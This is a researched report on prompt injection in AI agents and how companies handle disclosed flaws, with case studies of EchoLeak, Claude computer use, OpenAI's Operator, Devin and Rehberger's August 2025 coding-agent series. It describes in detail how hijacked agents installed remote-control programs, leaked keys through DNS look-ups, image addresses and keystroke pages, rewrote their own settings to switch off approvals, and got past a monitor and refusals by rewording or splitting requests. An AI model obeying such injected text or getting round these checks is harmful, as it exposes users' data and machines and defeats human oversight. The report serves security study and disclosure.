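# How AI companies release agent products with unresolved security flaws and respond when the flaws are reported

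## AI agents, prompt injection and how security flaws are reported

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it read data, run commands or act on websites for a user. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and other companies followed with agents that handle a customer's email, write software or browse the web. These products are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in a web page, email or file and the model that reads it follows the text as an instruction. Companies have sold agents while openly saying that they have no complete remedy for this.

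Outside researchers keep finding ways to exploit the weakness, and they report them through a procedure that the software industry developed for older kinds of flaws. Companies fix some of the reported flaws, but they refuse to fix others or don't respond. Competition may be one reason, because a company that holds its agent back until the design is safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Judging that explanation requires knowing how agents work and what normally happens to a report.

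### How an agent works

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness holds the user's logins and carries out the actions. The harness gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. If the model's output contains a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a mailbox or fetches a web page, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the whole conversation. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit.

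The company's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have brought back all end up in one text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained that this is very hard to secure because of how a language model works. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and nothing in that calculation marks some of them as instructions and the rest as material to work on.

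SQL injection looks like the same problem in databases. An attacker types part of a database command into a field on a web form, such as the name field, and a carelessly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can eliminate this flaw with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for an equivalent in language models. Seven months later he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

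Developers can still make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to put the user's instructions first, marking outside text and scanning it for attacks. David C advises assuming that some attacks will get through anyway and limiting what the agent can do when one does. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a highly privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He doubts that programmers can fix a language model in the sense that they can fix an ordinary confused deputy.

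### One email, step by step

For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent has permission to read the mailbox, open the user's stored files and fetch web pages. One message is from a stranger, who has added a line of white text on a white background below a friendly greeting. In that line, the stranger asks any AI assistant to look up the user's holiday dates and send them to the stranger's website.

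1. The model requests the new messages and the harness returns them, the stranger's included. White letters are plain text to a model. This step depends on permission to read content that outsiders can write.
2. The user's request and the stranger's now sit in the same text. If the model follows the stranger's, it asks for the file with the holiday dates, and the harness opens it, because the user has the right to open it. This step depends on permission to read private data.
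3. The model asks the harness to fetch a page from the stranger's site, with the holiday dates written into the web address. Web servers log the addresses that visitors request, so the stranger only has to read the log. This step depends on permission to communicate with the outside.
4. The model writes its summary of the morning's email, and the user may notice nothing.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination of permissions its name. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the agent must be able to read the stranger's message, open the user's file and send its contents out. But much of a mail assistant's job is reading mail from strangers. David C relays a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, the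 agent in the example would lose access to the user's files as soon as it opened the stranger's message, which would also make it less useful.

### The first report, 2022

The security company Preamble found prompt injection in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, before agents were on sale. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), it reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and kept the matter private. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, from the security firm NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credits Jon Cefalu with the report.

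The public learned of the flaw in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a joke, and the model output the joke. His examples worked more than four months after the private report. Within days, strangers were also steering a recruitment company's Twitter bot and got it to post a threat against the president. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September, and Preamble released its correspondence on 22 September.

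### From private report to publication

Security researchers normally practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and give the company a set time to fix it before they publish. Full disclosure means publishing the details of an unfixed flaw. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software), went through the full coordinated disclosure process. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the timeline.

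In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, sent Microsoft a working demonstration of an attack on Copilot. An outsider sends an email to an employee, and when the employee later asks Copilot a question, the answer contains an image whose web address includes internal data. The image loads automatically on the employee's screen, and the request for it sends the data outside the company. The attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards. The injection detector missed the email because it read like a note to a human colleague, and the filter that removed outside links missed one way of writing them. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Teams service that would fetch outside pages on request.

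A report of a security flaw first goes to triage, where staff decide whether it is valid, how serious it is and who handles it. Many companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, and publish its scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it covers. Companies differ in their written rules on prompt injection.

A flaw's severity is usually reported as a CVSS score from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login or a click from the victim, and how much it harms the confidentiality of data. Microsoft's answers for EchoLeak, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, were at or near the most severe options on those questions and produced a score of 9.3, or "critical". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*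 (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database did its own scoring and gave the flaw 7.5, or "high". The scores differ by almost two points even though both records describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no click, which suggests some caution when a researcher and a company disagree about severity.

A flaw may also receive a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and security teams use to track it. Microsoft can assign CVEs to flaws in its own products. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, shows that the number was reserved on 9 April 2025 and published on 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot on its own servers in May. It published the security advisory (a company's public notice of a flaw, the affected versions and the fix) on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs published its research. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone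 had used the flaw against customers.

Even if the report was made on the last day of January, publication came 131 days later, which is longer than either of the usual limits. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, set a limit of 90 days. Its researchers had earlier let each company choose the date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Delays matter because attackers find many of the same flaws. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before a fix was available, so companies had met the deadline in 95.5 per cent of cases.

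The 120-day limit comes from the *Disclosure Policy* of Zero Day Initiative, a programme that acquires flaws from researchers and passes them to the affected companies. The limit used to be 180 days, and Zero Day Initiative says the cut helped shorten the time companies take to fix flaws. If a company answers neither of two messages and an intermediary cannot reach it either, the programme may publish the flaw 15 business days after first contact. When a company tells Project Zero that it will not fix a reported issue, the team makes the report public, reasoning that an issue the company does not treat as a security flaw needs no secrecy.

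These periods are now shrinking. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists, and will shorten this period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. AI models have made it more likely that someone else, possibly a criminal, will find the same flaw, and attackers can now work out an attack from a published fix almost immediately. Project Zero chose a gradual schedule because companies warned that a sudden cut would expose users while repair teams were still catching up. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set periods of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, starting in January 2027. This policy covers flaws that Anthropic reports to other software makers and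 sets no deadline for reports that Anthropic receives about its own products.

### Where the procedure fits agents badly

All of this assumes that a flaw is a specific mistake in a specific version of a program, which someone else can reproduce and a programmer can fix. Prompt injection fits each of these assumptions poorly.

Blocking the specific malicious text is the easiest fix for a prompt injection and the least useful. David C warns against filtering for known bad phrases because an attacker can reword them in endless ways. The EchoLeak email shows how ordinary a working attack can look. A company that blocks only the exact wording in a report can close the report and leave its users about as exposed as before.

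Results also vary between runs. The same email may hijack an agent once and then fail, so a reviewer who tries it only once may reject a valid report. To deal with this, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). That gives reviewers a clear test, but a message that works one time in twenty would still hijack about 500 agents if sent to 10,000 users. Low success rates also make fixes hard to confirm. Even without a fix, an attack that works one time in twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures after a fix are weak evidence that the fix worked.

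Someone who runs software on their own machine can compare its version number with the one in the advisory. The EchoLeak record has only a dash in its version field and a tag marking the product as an exclusively hosted service. Microsoft could protect every customer at once without requiring them to install anything, but customers had no version number to check. A company can change a hosted agent without telling anyone, and an outsider whose attack stops working cannot easily tell whether the company fixed the flaw, the model changed, or the attack failed by chance. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero has always found it hard to determine whether a flaw is fixed, particularly in code that companies do not ship to users.

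*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack that stole data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own monitoring could miss the theft.

### Should researchers report every injection privately?

In April 2025 the essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* criticised treating each successful injection as a secret between researcher and company. It argues that when a company blocks one prompt, another turns up, often the same day, so calling the first one "fixed" gives customers false assurance about a risk the company accepted when it designed the agent. The essay compares injections to malware. Defenders share samples of new viruses as fast as they can instead of reporting each one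 privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. The essay still supports private disclosure when a company has made a risky design choice without realising it, but says the report should then concern the agent's architecture and not a particular prompt.

Thacker (2025), a bug hunter, estimates in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that in about 95 per cent of cases the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection, which a programmer can usually fix. To prevent data leaks, for example, the application can block images from unapproved sites, ask the user before sending an email, and refuse web requests to any address the user did not supply. The 95 per cent figure is his own impression, but past fixes support his argument. Willison listed more than a dozen products with such leaks, from ChatGPT to Slack, and found that the companies had promptly fixed almost all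 of them, usually by blocking the route through which data leaked. Amazon, for example, stopped its Q assistant from displaying links (*Trust No AI*, 2024).

Some agents also lack necessary permission checks. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. The email could contain external images, and opening it could send out links to the user's files. Thacker complains that some companies close a report like this as a duplicate of another because both mention prompt injection, even though the flaws and their fixes have nothing else in common.

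Copilot's history offers some support for both private reporting and the case against secrecy. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier attack that leaked data through a link the user had to click. A researcher reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Six months later, Aim Labs had a new way to leak data that needed no click. Microsoft did repair both flaws, and publishing either attack beforehand would have put customers at risk, so private reporting had a clear purpose. But the July fix blocked only one way of leaking data. When a report contains only a new wording for an attack the company already knows about, there is no comparable repair to wait for, and the essay's case against secrecy is much stronger.

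Some prompt injections can do harm without any way to send data out. Thacker gives the example of an agent that reads security logs and raises alarms. An attacker who can write to the logs may be able to make the agent ignore a break-in, and the only sure safeguard is a human who reviews everything, which defeats the purpose of the agent. Miessler (2025) goes further in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, arguing that a model's failure to separate instructions from data is always a vulnerability, whether or not it can be patched, because people who dismiss it as background risk stop looking for better designs. But he accepts that bug bounty programs should ask for a demonstrated attack and its impact, since they exist to fix specific problems.

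Researchers also disagree about whether to publish the text of attacks. Disesdi Susanna Cox argued in November 2025 that public collections only help attackers, because no company can patch the underlying weakness. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replied that defences which stop 50 to 90 per cent of attacks are still valuable, that defenders need example attacks to build them, and that capable attackers can already generate their own. Miessler works in the field Cox was criticising. He does not defend publishing prompts that have worked against a particular client, which he says the testers he knows keep private.

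## October 2024 to January 2025: Anthropic releases a computer-using agent while OpenAI waits

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic let developers try a model that operates a computer. OpenAI was working on a similar agent but did not release it until 23 January 2025. Journalists reported that OpenAI waited partly because of prompt injection, a known risk for both companies' agents.

### A beta for developers

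Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced computer use as a public beta for developers building on Anthropic's models. The model looks at screenshots, works out how many pixels to move the cursor, and replies with an instruction to click or type, which the developer's program carries out. Willison's *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024) explained that developers had to supply their own computer, most easily by running a Docker container, a walled-off environment that behaves much like a separate machine. Anthropic provided a container that started with a single command.

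The agent was not very good yet. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, it completed 14.9 per cent of the tasks, or 22 per cent when allowed more steps. The next-best system completed just under 8 per cent, and people usually complete 70 to 75 per cent. Anthropic admitted in *Developing a computer use model* that Claude had accidentally stopped a screen recording while staff were filming a demonstration, and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it broke off a coding task to look through photographs of Yellowstone.

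Anthropic said it released the agent in that state because it wanted feedback from developers and thought an early release was safer than a late one. Anthropic grades its models by how much damage they could do, and this one was still at level 2, below the levels that call for safeguards against catastrophe. Releasing it then meant that Anthropic could "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high". That is a reasonable argument for exposing a weak model to attack early, but it is less clear why Anthropic had to do so in a public beta, since a closed trial with hired attackers would also have turned up problems.

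Anthropic disclosed the risk in a red "Caution" box in its documentation, which warned that Claude would sometimes obey commands in web pages or images even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. Willison (2024) also quoted a passage in which Anthropic said it had trained the model to resist prompt injections. For computer use, Anthropic also advised developers to give the agent its own virtual machine, keep sensitive data away from it, restrict it to the websites it needs and have a human in the loop.

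This advice was sound because it limited the combination of permissions that makes data theft possible, but it also ruled out much of what the agent was for. One of Anthropic's own examples was asking the agent to fill out a form using "data from my computer and online", which requires access to both private data and the web. Developers who wanted the agent to do such tasks had to give up some of the protection, and Anthropic left that choice to them.

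### Three days to a hijacked machine

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who wrote *Trust No AI*, described his attack within days of the agent's release in *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He prepared a program that connects the computer running it to his server, so that he can operate that computer remotely. He then used a web page to try to get Claude to install the program.

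His first attempts asked Claude to download the file with a typed command, and Claude objected that the address was untrusted. He then tried an approach that might work on a person, a page with one friendly sentence asking the computer to download a "support tool" and launch it. Claude clicked the link. The persistence that makes an agent useful then helped the attacker considerably. When Claude couldn't find the file at first, it searched the disk, changed the file's permissions so that it could run, and started it.

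On 25 October, three days after the release, Willison (2024) linked to the demonstration in a short note also titled *ZombAIs*. He pointed out that Anthropic had warned of exactly this, but still found it "somewhat jarring" how easy it was. The security firm HiddenLayer had published its own demonstration a day earlier in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024).

The harm an attacker could do this way depends on what the machine holds. Rehberger had taken over a container, and a developer who followed the advice would have kept personal files out of it. But the start-up command that Willison reproduced passes the developer's Anthropic access key into the container, and anyone with that key can run up charges on the account.

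Rehberger credited Anthropic with being open about the danger and presented his result as a design problem in all such agents. He did not mention reporting it privately to the company. A private report would probably have added little, since the documentation already warned of the danger.

### The reported delay at OpenAI

The press treated the release as part of a race. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024) said that Anthropic "stole a march" on OpenAI, even though Anthropic had positioned itself as the more safety-conscious company. The day after the release, the technology outlet The Information published Palazzolo's *Anthropic Pulls Ahead in the AI Agent Race* (2024).

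OpenAI's plans became public three weeks later in a Bloomberg story that TechCentral carried. The story cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said OpenAI's leaders told staff at a meeting on 13 November that the company would release an agent codenamed Operator in January. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

On 7 January 2025 The Information published "Why OpenAI is Taking So Long to Launch Agents", also by Stephanie Palazzolo. The fullest open account of the article is Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, on the news site Futurism. According to Landymore, The Information attributed the delay to OpenAI's continuing trouble with prompt injection. An OpenAI employee said that an agent in control of a computer is exposed to more attacks than a chatbot and can do more harm once hijacked.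 Some OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and then only advised developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data. That description omits Claude's training against injections, but the main protection was indeed advice.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint under his own name. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) reported in a 7 January update that he had criticised Anthropic for releasing an agent without proper safeguards and said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. His exact wording is uncertain, because All Global News' *OpenAI Agent Tool Release Date*, a rewritten copy of a TechCrunch article, quotes him as imagining "the negative reactions" to such a release. That article adds that former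 employees were among those accusing OpenAI of putting fast releases ahead of safety.

Zaremba was not a neutral judge, because he was criticising a competitor's product shortly before OpenAI launched its own, Operator. OpenAI's launch post lists him among the leadership. His remark was also about how the public would react, not how dangerous the agent was. If he was right that people would forgive Anthropic more readily, OpenAI had a reason to wait that was unrelated to the size of the risk. Neither Landymore nor The Decoder reports a reply from Anthropic. The closest thing to one is the argument for early release that Anthropic had already published in October.

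Anthropic's reasons and warnings come from the company itself. Zaremba's criticism is on the record, but its wording is second-hand. The claim that prompt injection held Operator back rests on unnamed sources. It is plausible, given how much work OpenAI later described on this problem, but OpenAI never mentions postponing anything in its launch documents. According to the November report, OpenAI told staff at a meeting that month that it would launch in January, and it did, so any delay must have happened before that meeting or already been part of the plan.

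### Operator's safeguards

OpenAI offered Operator only to US subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Willison, in *Introducing Operator* (2025), thought Operator looked very similar to Anthropic's demo but was "much more of a product". OpenAI ran the browser on its own servers, and a customer only had to visit a website and type a request.

OpenAI built safeguards into Operator. The agent was supposed to ask for approval before sending an email or placing an order, and to hand control to the user when a site required a password or card number. It declined banking transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, it required the user to watch and paused if they left the page. A second model, the monitor, checked the screen and stopped the task if it detected a possible prompt injection.

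OpenAI published test results for most of this in its *Operator System Card* (2025). On 607 tasks drawn from OpenAI's list of risky actions, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. To test prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model fell for 62 per cent of them with no protection, 47 per cent with written instructions to be careful, and 23 per cent, or about seven, after all the changes to the model. Staff who reviewed these by hand considered only one truly concerning, and the monitor caught it.

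The monitor's own figures look better. It detected 99 per cent of 77 injection attempts from OpenAI's test sessions, missing one borderline case that had not worked on Operator anyway. But OpenAI also disclosed that the detection rate had been 79 per cent until one of those sessions uncovered new attacks, and that it then raised the rate to 99 per cent in a day. Updating a defence that fast is useful, but the 99 per cent covers attacks OpenAI had already seen, so the earlier 79 per cent may be a better guide to how the monitor handles new ones.

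False alarms were rare, at 46 in 13,704 harmless screens, but attacks are presumably much rarer. If, for illustration, one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and users would get used to dismissing them. Willison passed on an early example in which Operator stopped to warn a user about a suspicious sentence on the screen, which was a caption the user had asked it to put on a meme.

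OpenAI called resistance to prompt injection "an open research problem" and expected attackers to invent new injections. Its outside testers had worked partly with mock websites and emails to avoid doing real damage, so they may have missed the worst cases.

### Stealing data one keystroke at a time

Rehberger paid for a month of Operator and found a way past its safeguards, which he described in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*. He noticed that Operator usually asked for confirmation before it submitted a form but rarely before it typed something, so he built a web page that sent each character to his server as soon as anyone typed it.

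He put the injection in an issue on GitHub, a code-sharing site where strangers can post issues on most projects. When he asked Operator to look into the issue, it followed the planted text to his page. It then went to a site where he was logged in, opened the account settings, copied the private email address and typed it into his page. The attack worked on Hacker News, The Guardian and Booking.com, where it exposed data including a home address and phone number.

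Some of the defences worked. When he tried to make Operator change account details by clicking an "Update" button, it nearly always stopped to ask for confirmation. The monitor also caught some of his attempts at data theft. OpenAI had said at launch that it could add newly flagged patterns to the monitor within hours. He waited a few days to see whether the monitor had learned from his attempts, refined his text, and often got past it on the next try.

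Rehberger sent OpenAI the details and videos about three weeks before he published, which puts his post in mid-February 2025 at the earliest. The demonstrations worked reliably until about a week before publication, then stopped. OpenAI seems to have acted quickly, within about two weeks of the report. But Rehberger's post contains no statement from OpenAI, and he wrote that he didn't know what the company had changed. Neither he nor Operator's customers could tell whether it had blocked the typing route in general or only his particular page, and he warned that more bypasses very likely existed.

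### What the delay bought

OpenAI's agent, Operator, was harder to attack than Claude. One sentence on a plain web page was enough against Claude, while Operator took a purpose-built page and several rounds of refinement. A successful attacker also got no remote control of the customer's computer, because the browser ran on OpenAI's servers. But Operator's customers were meant to log in to real accounts, and a hijacked agent could read whatever those accounts contained, which may well be worth more to a thief than full control of a nearly empty container.

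Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from waiting. OpenAI was also training a new model and building a hosted service during those months, and would have needed the time anyway. The wait didn't produce a complete fix. In December 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*, OpenAI said that such attacks on its later browser would probably persist.

Waiting may not have hurt OpenAI much. In July 2025 it merged Operator into a product called ChatGPT agent, which The Information later reported had missed an internal target of reaching 10 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. At its peak, around launch, about four million paying subscribers used it each week, according to a person with knowledge of the effort. Anthropic's three-month head start probably mattered less than the headlines of October 2024 implied, though neither company could have known that when it chose its release date.

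The episode is weak evidence about whether competition drives release dates. OpenAI launched three months after Anthropic, and only to a small group at first, which suggests that fear of falling behind didn't set its schedule. But it also launched with the central problem unsolved, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have waited longer without a rival on the market.

The products were also meant for different users, which would have affected timing even without competition. Anthropic's beta was for people who could read a warning and set up a container, while Operator was for people who wanted help with tasks such as ordering groceries, so OpenAI had to build in the protection, which takes longer. OpenAI treated developers differently when it began offering Operator's model to a selected group of them on 11 March 2025. It warned that an injection could do more damage there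 because the model might be running on someone's own operating system. It supplied a Docker setup and recommended isolated environments and human oversight, much as Anthropic had done 140 days earlier, but it also kept Operator's automatic check for injections. Anthropic was slower to serve the general public. Although its browser extension came sooner, it didn't give ordinary subscribers an agent that could control their own desktops until March 2026, according to VentureBeat, fourteen months after Operator.

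## April to August 2025: coding agents and unanswered reports

Companies were also selling agents that write software, and these need more dangerous permissions than an agent that orders groceries. A coding agent reads a project's files, looks things up on the web and runs commands, either on the programmer's computer or on a machine the company provides. Both machines often hold passwords and access keys. Strangers can write part of what the agent reads, such as the issues on a public project.

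Rehberger, who had hijacked Claude and Operator, reported flaws in several of these products in the spring and summer of 2025. In August he published a post a day about them. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the series aimed to raise awareness and draw attention to unresponsive companies, "to encourage accountability and timely action". The *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, mostly on coding agents.

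### The AI Kill Chain

The attacks follow the same three steps, which *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the conference paper on the project, calls the AI Kill Chain. The first is a prompt injection, for example in a web page, an issue or a code comment. The agent then becomes a confused deputy and uses its permissions on the attacker's behalf. Finally, without asking for human approval, the harness runs whatever tool the agent requests. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, stresses the last step because many products rely on a human to approve each risky action.

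No company could reliably prevent the first two steps, so much of the series is about getting past the approval.

One way is to find a harmful command that needs no approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked before running most commands but exempted a list it treated as harmless. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Rehberger found the list in the program and asked Claude to look for dangerous entries. Claude picked out four commands that contact other computers or look up their names. Looking up a name sends a request to whoever runs that internet domain, so an attacker who runs one can have the agent look up a name that starts with a stolen key, then read the key in the domain's request log.

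Claude refused blunt requests for the file with the keys and would not contact addresses that security testers commonly use. It complied after Rehberger reworded the request and used his own domain. A real attacker would presumably also avoid the testers' addresses.

The other way is to make the agent switch the approval off. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how Microsoft's coding agent could write files in a project without asking, including the settings file, where one added line turned off every confirmation. An injected instruction could make Copilot add that line and then run any command the attacker chose on the user's computer, which is known as remote code execution. Sourcegraph's Amp and Amazon's Kiro could also rewrite their own settings.

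Rehberger's last post described AgentHopper, a test virus that combined several of these flaws. The slides for his December talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), show how it worked. When a programmer asked an agent about infected code, the agent read injected text with separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro. The instructions made the agent install a program that copied itself into the programmer's other projects. Rehberger restricted the virus to demonstration projects and made it wait for his approval before spreading. The companies had already fixed the flaws it used.

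The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the Copilot flaw in the flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). CISA noted no known exploitation and answered "no" to whether attackers could automate an attack. The second finding is consistent with AgentHopper, which needed a programmer to open the infected code with an agent. According to Rehberger's slides, the virus could become a worm, spreading without anyone's help, where companies run coding agents automatically when building software.

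### Ten repairs and six open flaws

The table sorts sixteen cases from the series by outcome. They cover 18 of the 29 posts, because the three posts on Devin, Cognition's coding agent, are based on one set of reports made the same day and count as one case. The table leaves out the posts on AgentHopper, Manus and deep research agents, both posts on OpenHands, two of the three on Google's Jules, three of the four on Windsurf, and one of the three on Amazon Q. The last column gives the time from the report to Rehberger's post. A dash marks an unknown value.

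| Product and flaw | Reported | First reply | Fix | CVE | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, image addresses | October 2024 | – | None at publication; fixed by December 2025 | – | 274–304 |
| ChatGPT Codex, approved sites | 10 June 2025 | Closed the same day | None at publication | – | 53 |
| Anthropic's file server, folder check | – | – | By 1 July | CVE-2025-53110 | – |
| Cursor, diagrams | 30 June | – | Resolved 7 July, released 29 July | CVE-2025-54132 | 35 |
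| Amp, own settings | July | – | Before 5 August | – | 35 or fewer |
| Amp, hidden text | – | – | Before 16 August | – | – |
| Amp, images | 14 June | – | Before 17 August | – | 64 |
| Devin, several flaws | 6 April | Receipt, within days | None at publication | – | 122–124 |
| Claude Code, name look-ups | 26 May | Rated high, quickly | 6 June | CVE-2025-55284 | 77 |
| GitHub Copilot, own settings | 29 June | Flaw confirmed | 12 August | CVE-2025-53773 | 44 |
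| Jules, hidden text | February 2024, in an earlier Google product | – | None in the model by December 2025 | – | 533–561 |
| Amazon Q, name look-ups | – | – | By 7 October | None | – |
| Amazon Q, running commands | 5 July | – | 17 July | None | 45 |
| Kiro, own settings | 15 July | – | By 5 August | None | 42 |
| Cline, images | 29 May | None | None at publication | – | 90 |
| Windsurf, tool approval | 30 May | Receipt, within days | None at publication; later in progress | – | 90 |

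When Rehberger published, companies had fixed ten of the sixteen flaws and left six open. Most of the open flaws had been given more time than the fixed ones. Rehberger waited at least 90 days on each open flaw except the one in Codex, where OpenAI had closed the report. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in 11 days, and Amazon fixed the command flaw in Amazon Q in 12.

The quick repairs were mostly narrow. Rehberger suggested that Anthropic take the four commands off its list. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes how Cursor, a popular code editor, drew diagrams that could load pictures from any website, with stolen data in the picture's address. The file server gives models access to chosen folders through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Because of an ordinary programming mistake, it checked only how a folder's path began, so permission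 for one folder also opened any other whose path started the same way. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) credits another researcher, Elad Beber, with finding that mistake.

Microsoft took longer, 44 days. A few weeks after Rehberger's report, it told him it was already tracking the flaw, which at least two other people had also found. Secrecy gives little protection when three outsiders find the same flaw independently in one summer, so companies have reason to treat the deadline as urgent.

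Sourcegraph fixed all three flaws that Embrace The Red described in Amp. One involved Amp's settings (*Amp Code*), another involved hidden text (a second *Amp Code* post), and the third allowed data exfiltration through image rendering (*Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*).

Amazon fixed the flaws quickly but was slow to tell its customers. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* compares the command flaw with the one in Copilot, which let an attacker do the same damage. Microsoft issued a CVE for the Copilot flaw, but Amazon didn't issue one for Amazon Q or, according to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, for Kiro. Amazon published a bulletin on 7 October, 82 days after it had fixed the command flaw. The copy in OffSeq's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro Prompt Injection Issue* (2025) says that Amazon is aware of Rehberger's posts, and it tells customers to upgrade. Amazon Q runs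 as an extension on the programmer's computer, so anyone who hadn't updated was still exposed. A security team that relied on CVEs to find dangerous versions would have missed the vulnerable ones.

The sixteen cases show that a company could repair this kind of flaw within weeks, and that some well-known companies didn't. Ten out of sixteen doesn't estimate how often the industry fixes its agents, because one researcher picked the products, looked for the kinds of flaw he already knew, and ran the series partly to expose companies that didn't respond. Including the missing posts could also change the totals. The other three posts on Windsurf would probably count as unfixed, since the company was still working on his reports after he began publishing them.

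### Devin: 122 days

Cognition sells Devin as an AI software engineer. It runs on a machine that Cognition provides, with a browser, a command line and, by default, unrestricted internet access. Customers can assign it a task through the workplace chat service Slack and let it run unattended. In April 2025 Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access.

Rehberger's first attack on Devin, described in Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, resembled the one he had used on Claude six months earlier. He asked Devin to investigate an issue on GitHub that mentioned a "support tool". Like Claude, Devin followed the link, got round a permission error and ran the program, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. Devin sometimes cancelled the program soon afterwards, so Rehberger prepared commands that ran as soon as the connection opened. Cancelling then came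 too late to protect the machine's secrets.

Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes several ways to get data out of Devin. Devin could send it with a command, open a web address that contained it, or display an image whose address contained it. The trick OpenAI had blocked in Operator also worked, and Devin pasted access keys for Slack and another service into Rehberger's page. Slack can load a preview of any posted link, which would have sent the data out without a click, but Cognition had apparently turned previews off for Devin's messages.

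The third post, Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, concerns a tool that gives a program on Devin's machine a public web address. Cognition had built it so that customers could look at a website Devin was developing. Devin refused when Rehberger's page asked for the whole attack at once, so he split it over two pages. The first got Devin to start a small web server that listed the machine's files, and the second got it to make the server public and send him the address. Each request looks like normal development work, so a defence that relies on the model to recognise an attack can miss it.

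Rehberger reported all this to Cognition on 6 April, and Cognition acknowledged the report a few days later. He then asked several times about the status of the fixes and about coordinating publication, but got no answer. On 6 August, 122 days after reporting the flaws, he published the first post.

Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025), last updated that January, promised an acknowledgement within 48 hours and a fix for valid reports "as quickly as possible". It also asked researchers not to publish before Cognition had resolved the flaw, but set no deadline for resolving it. A researcher who followed the policy would therefore still have been silent on day 122, and customers would have kept connecting Devin to their systems without knowing about the flaw.

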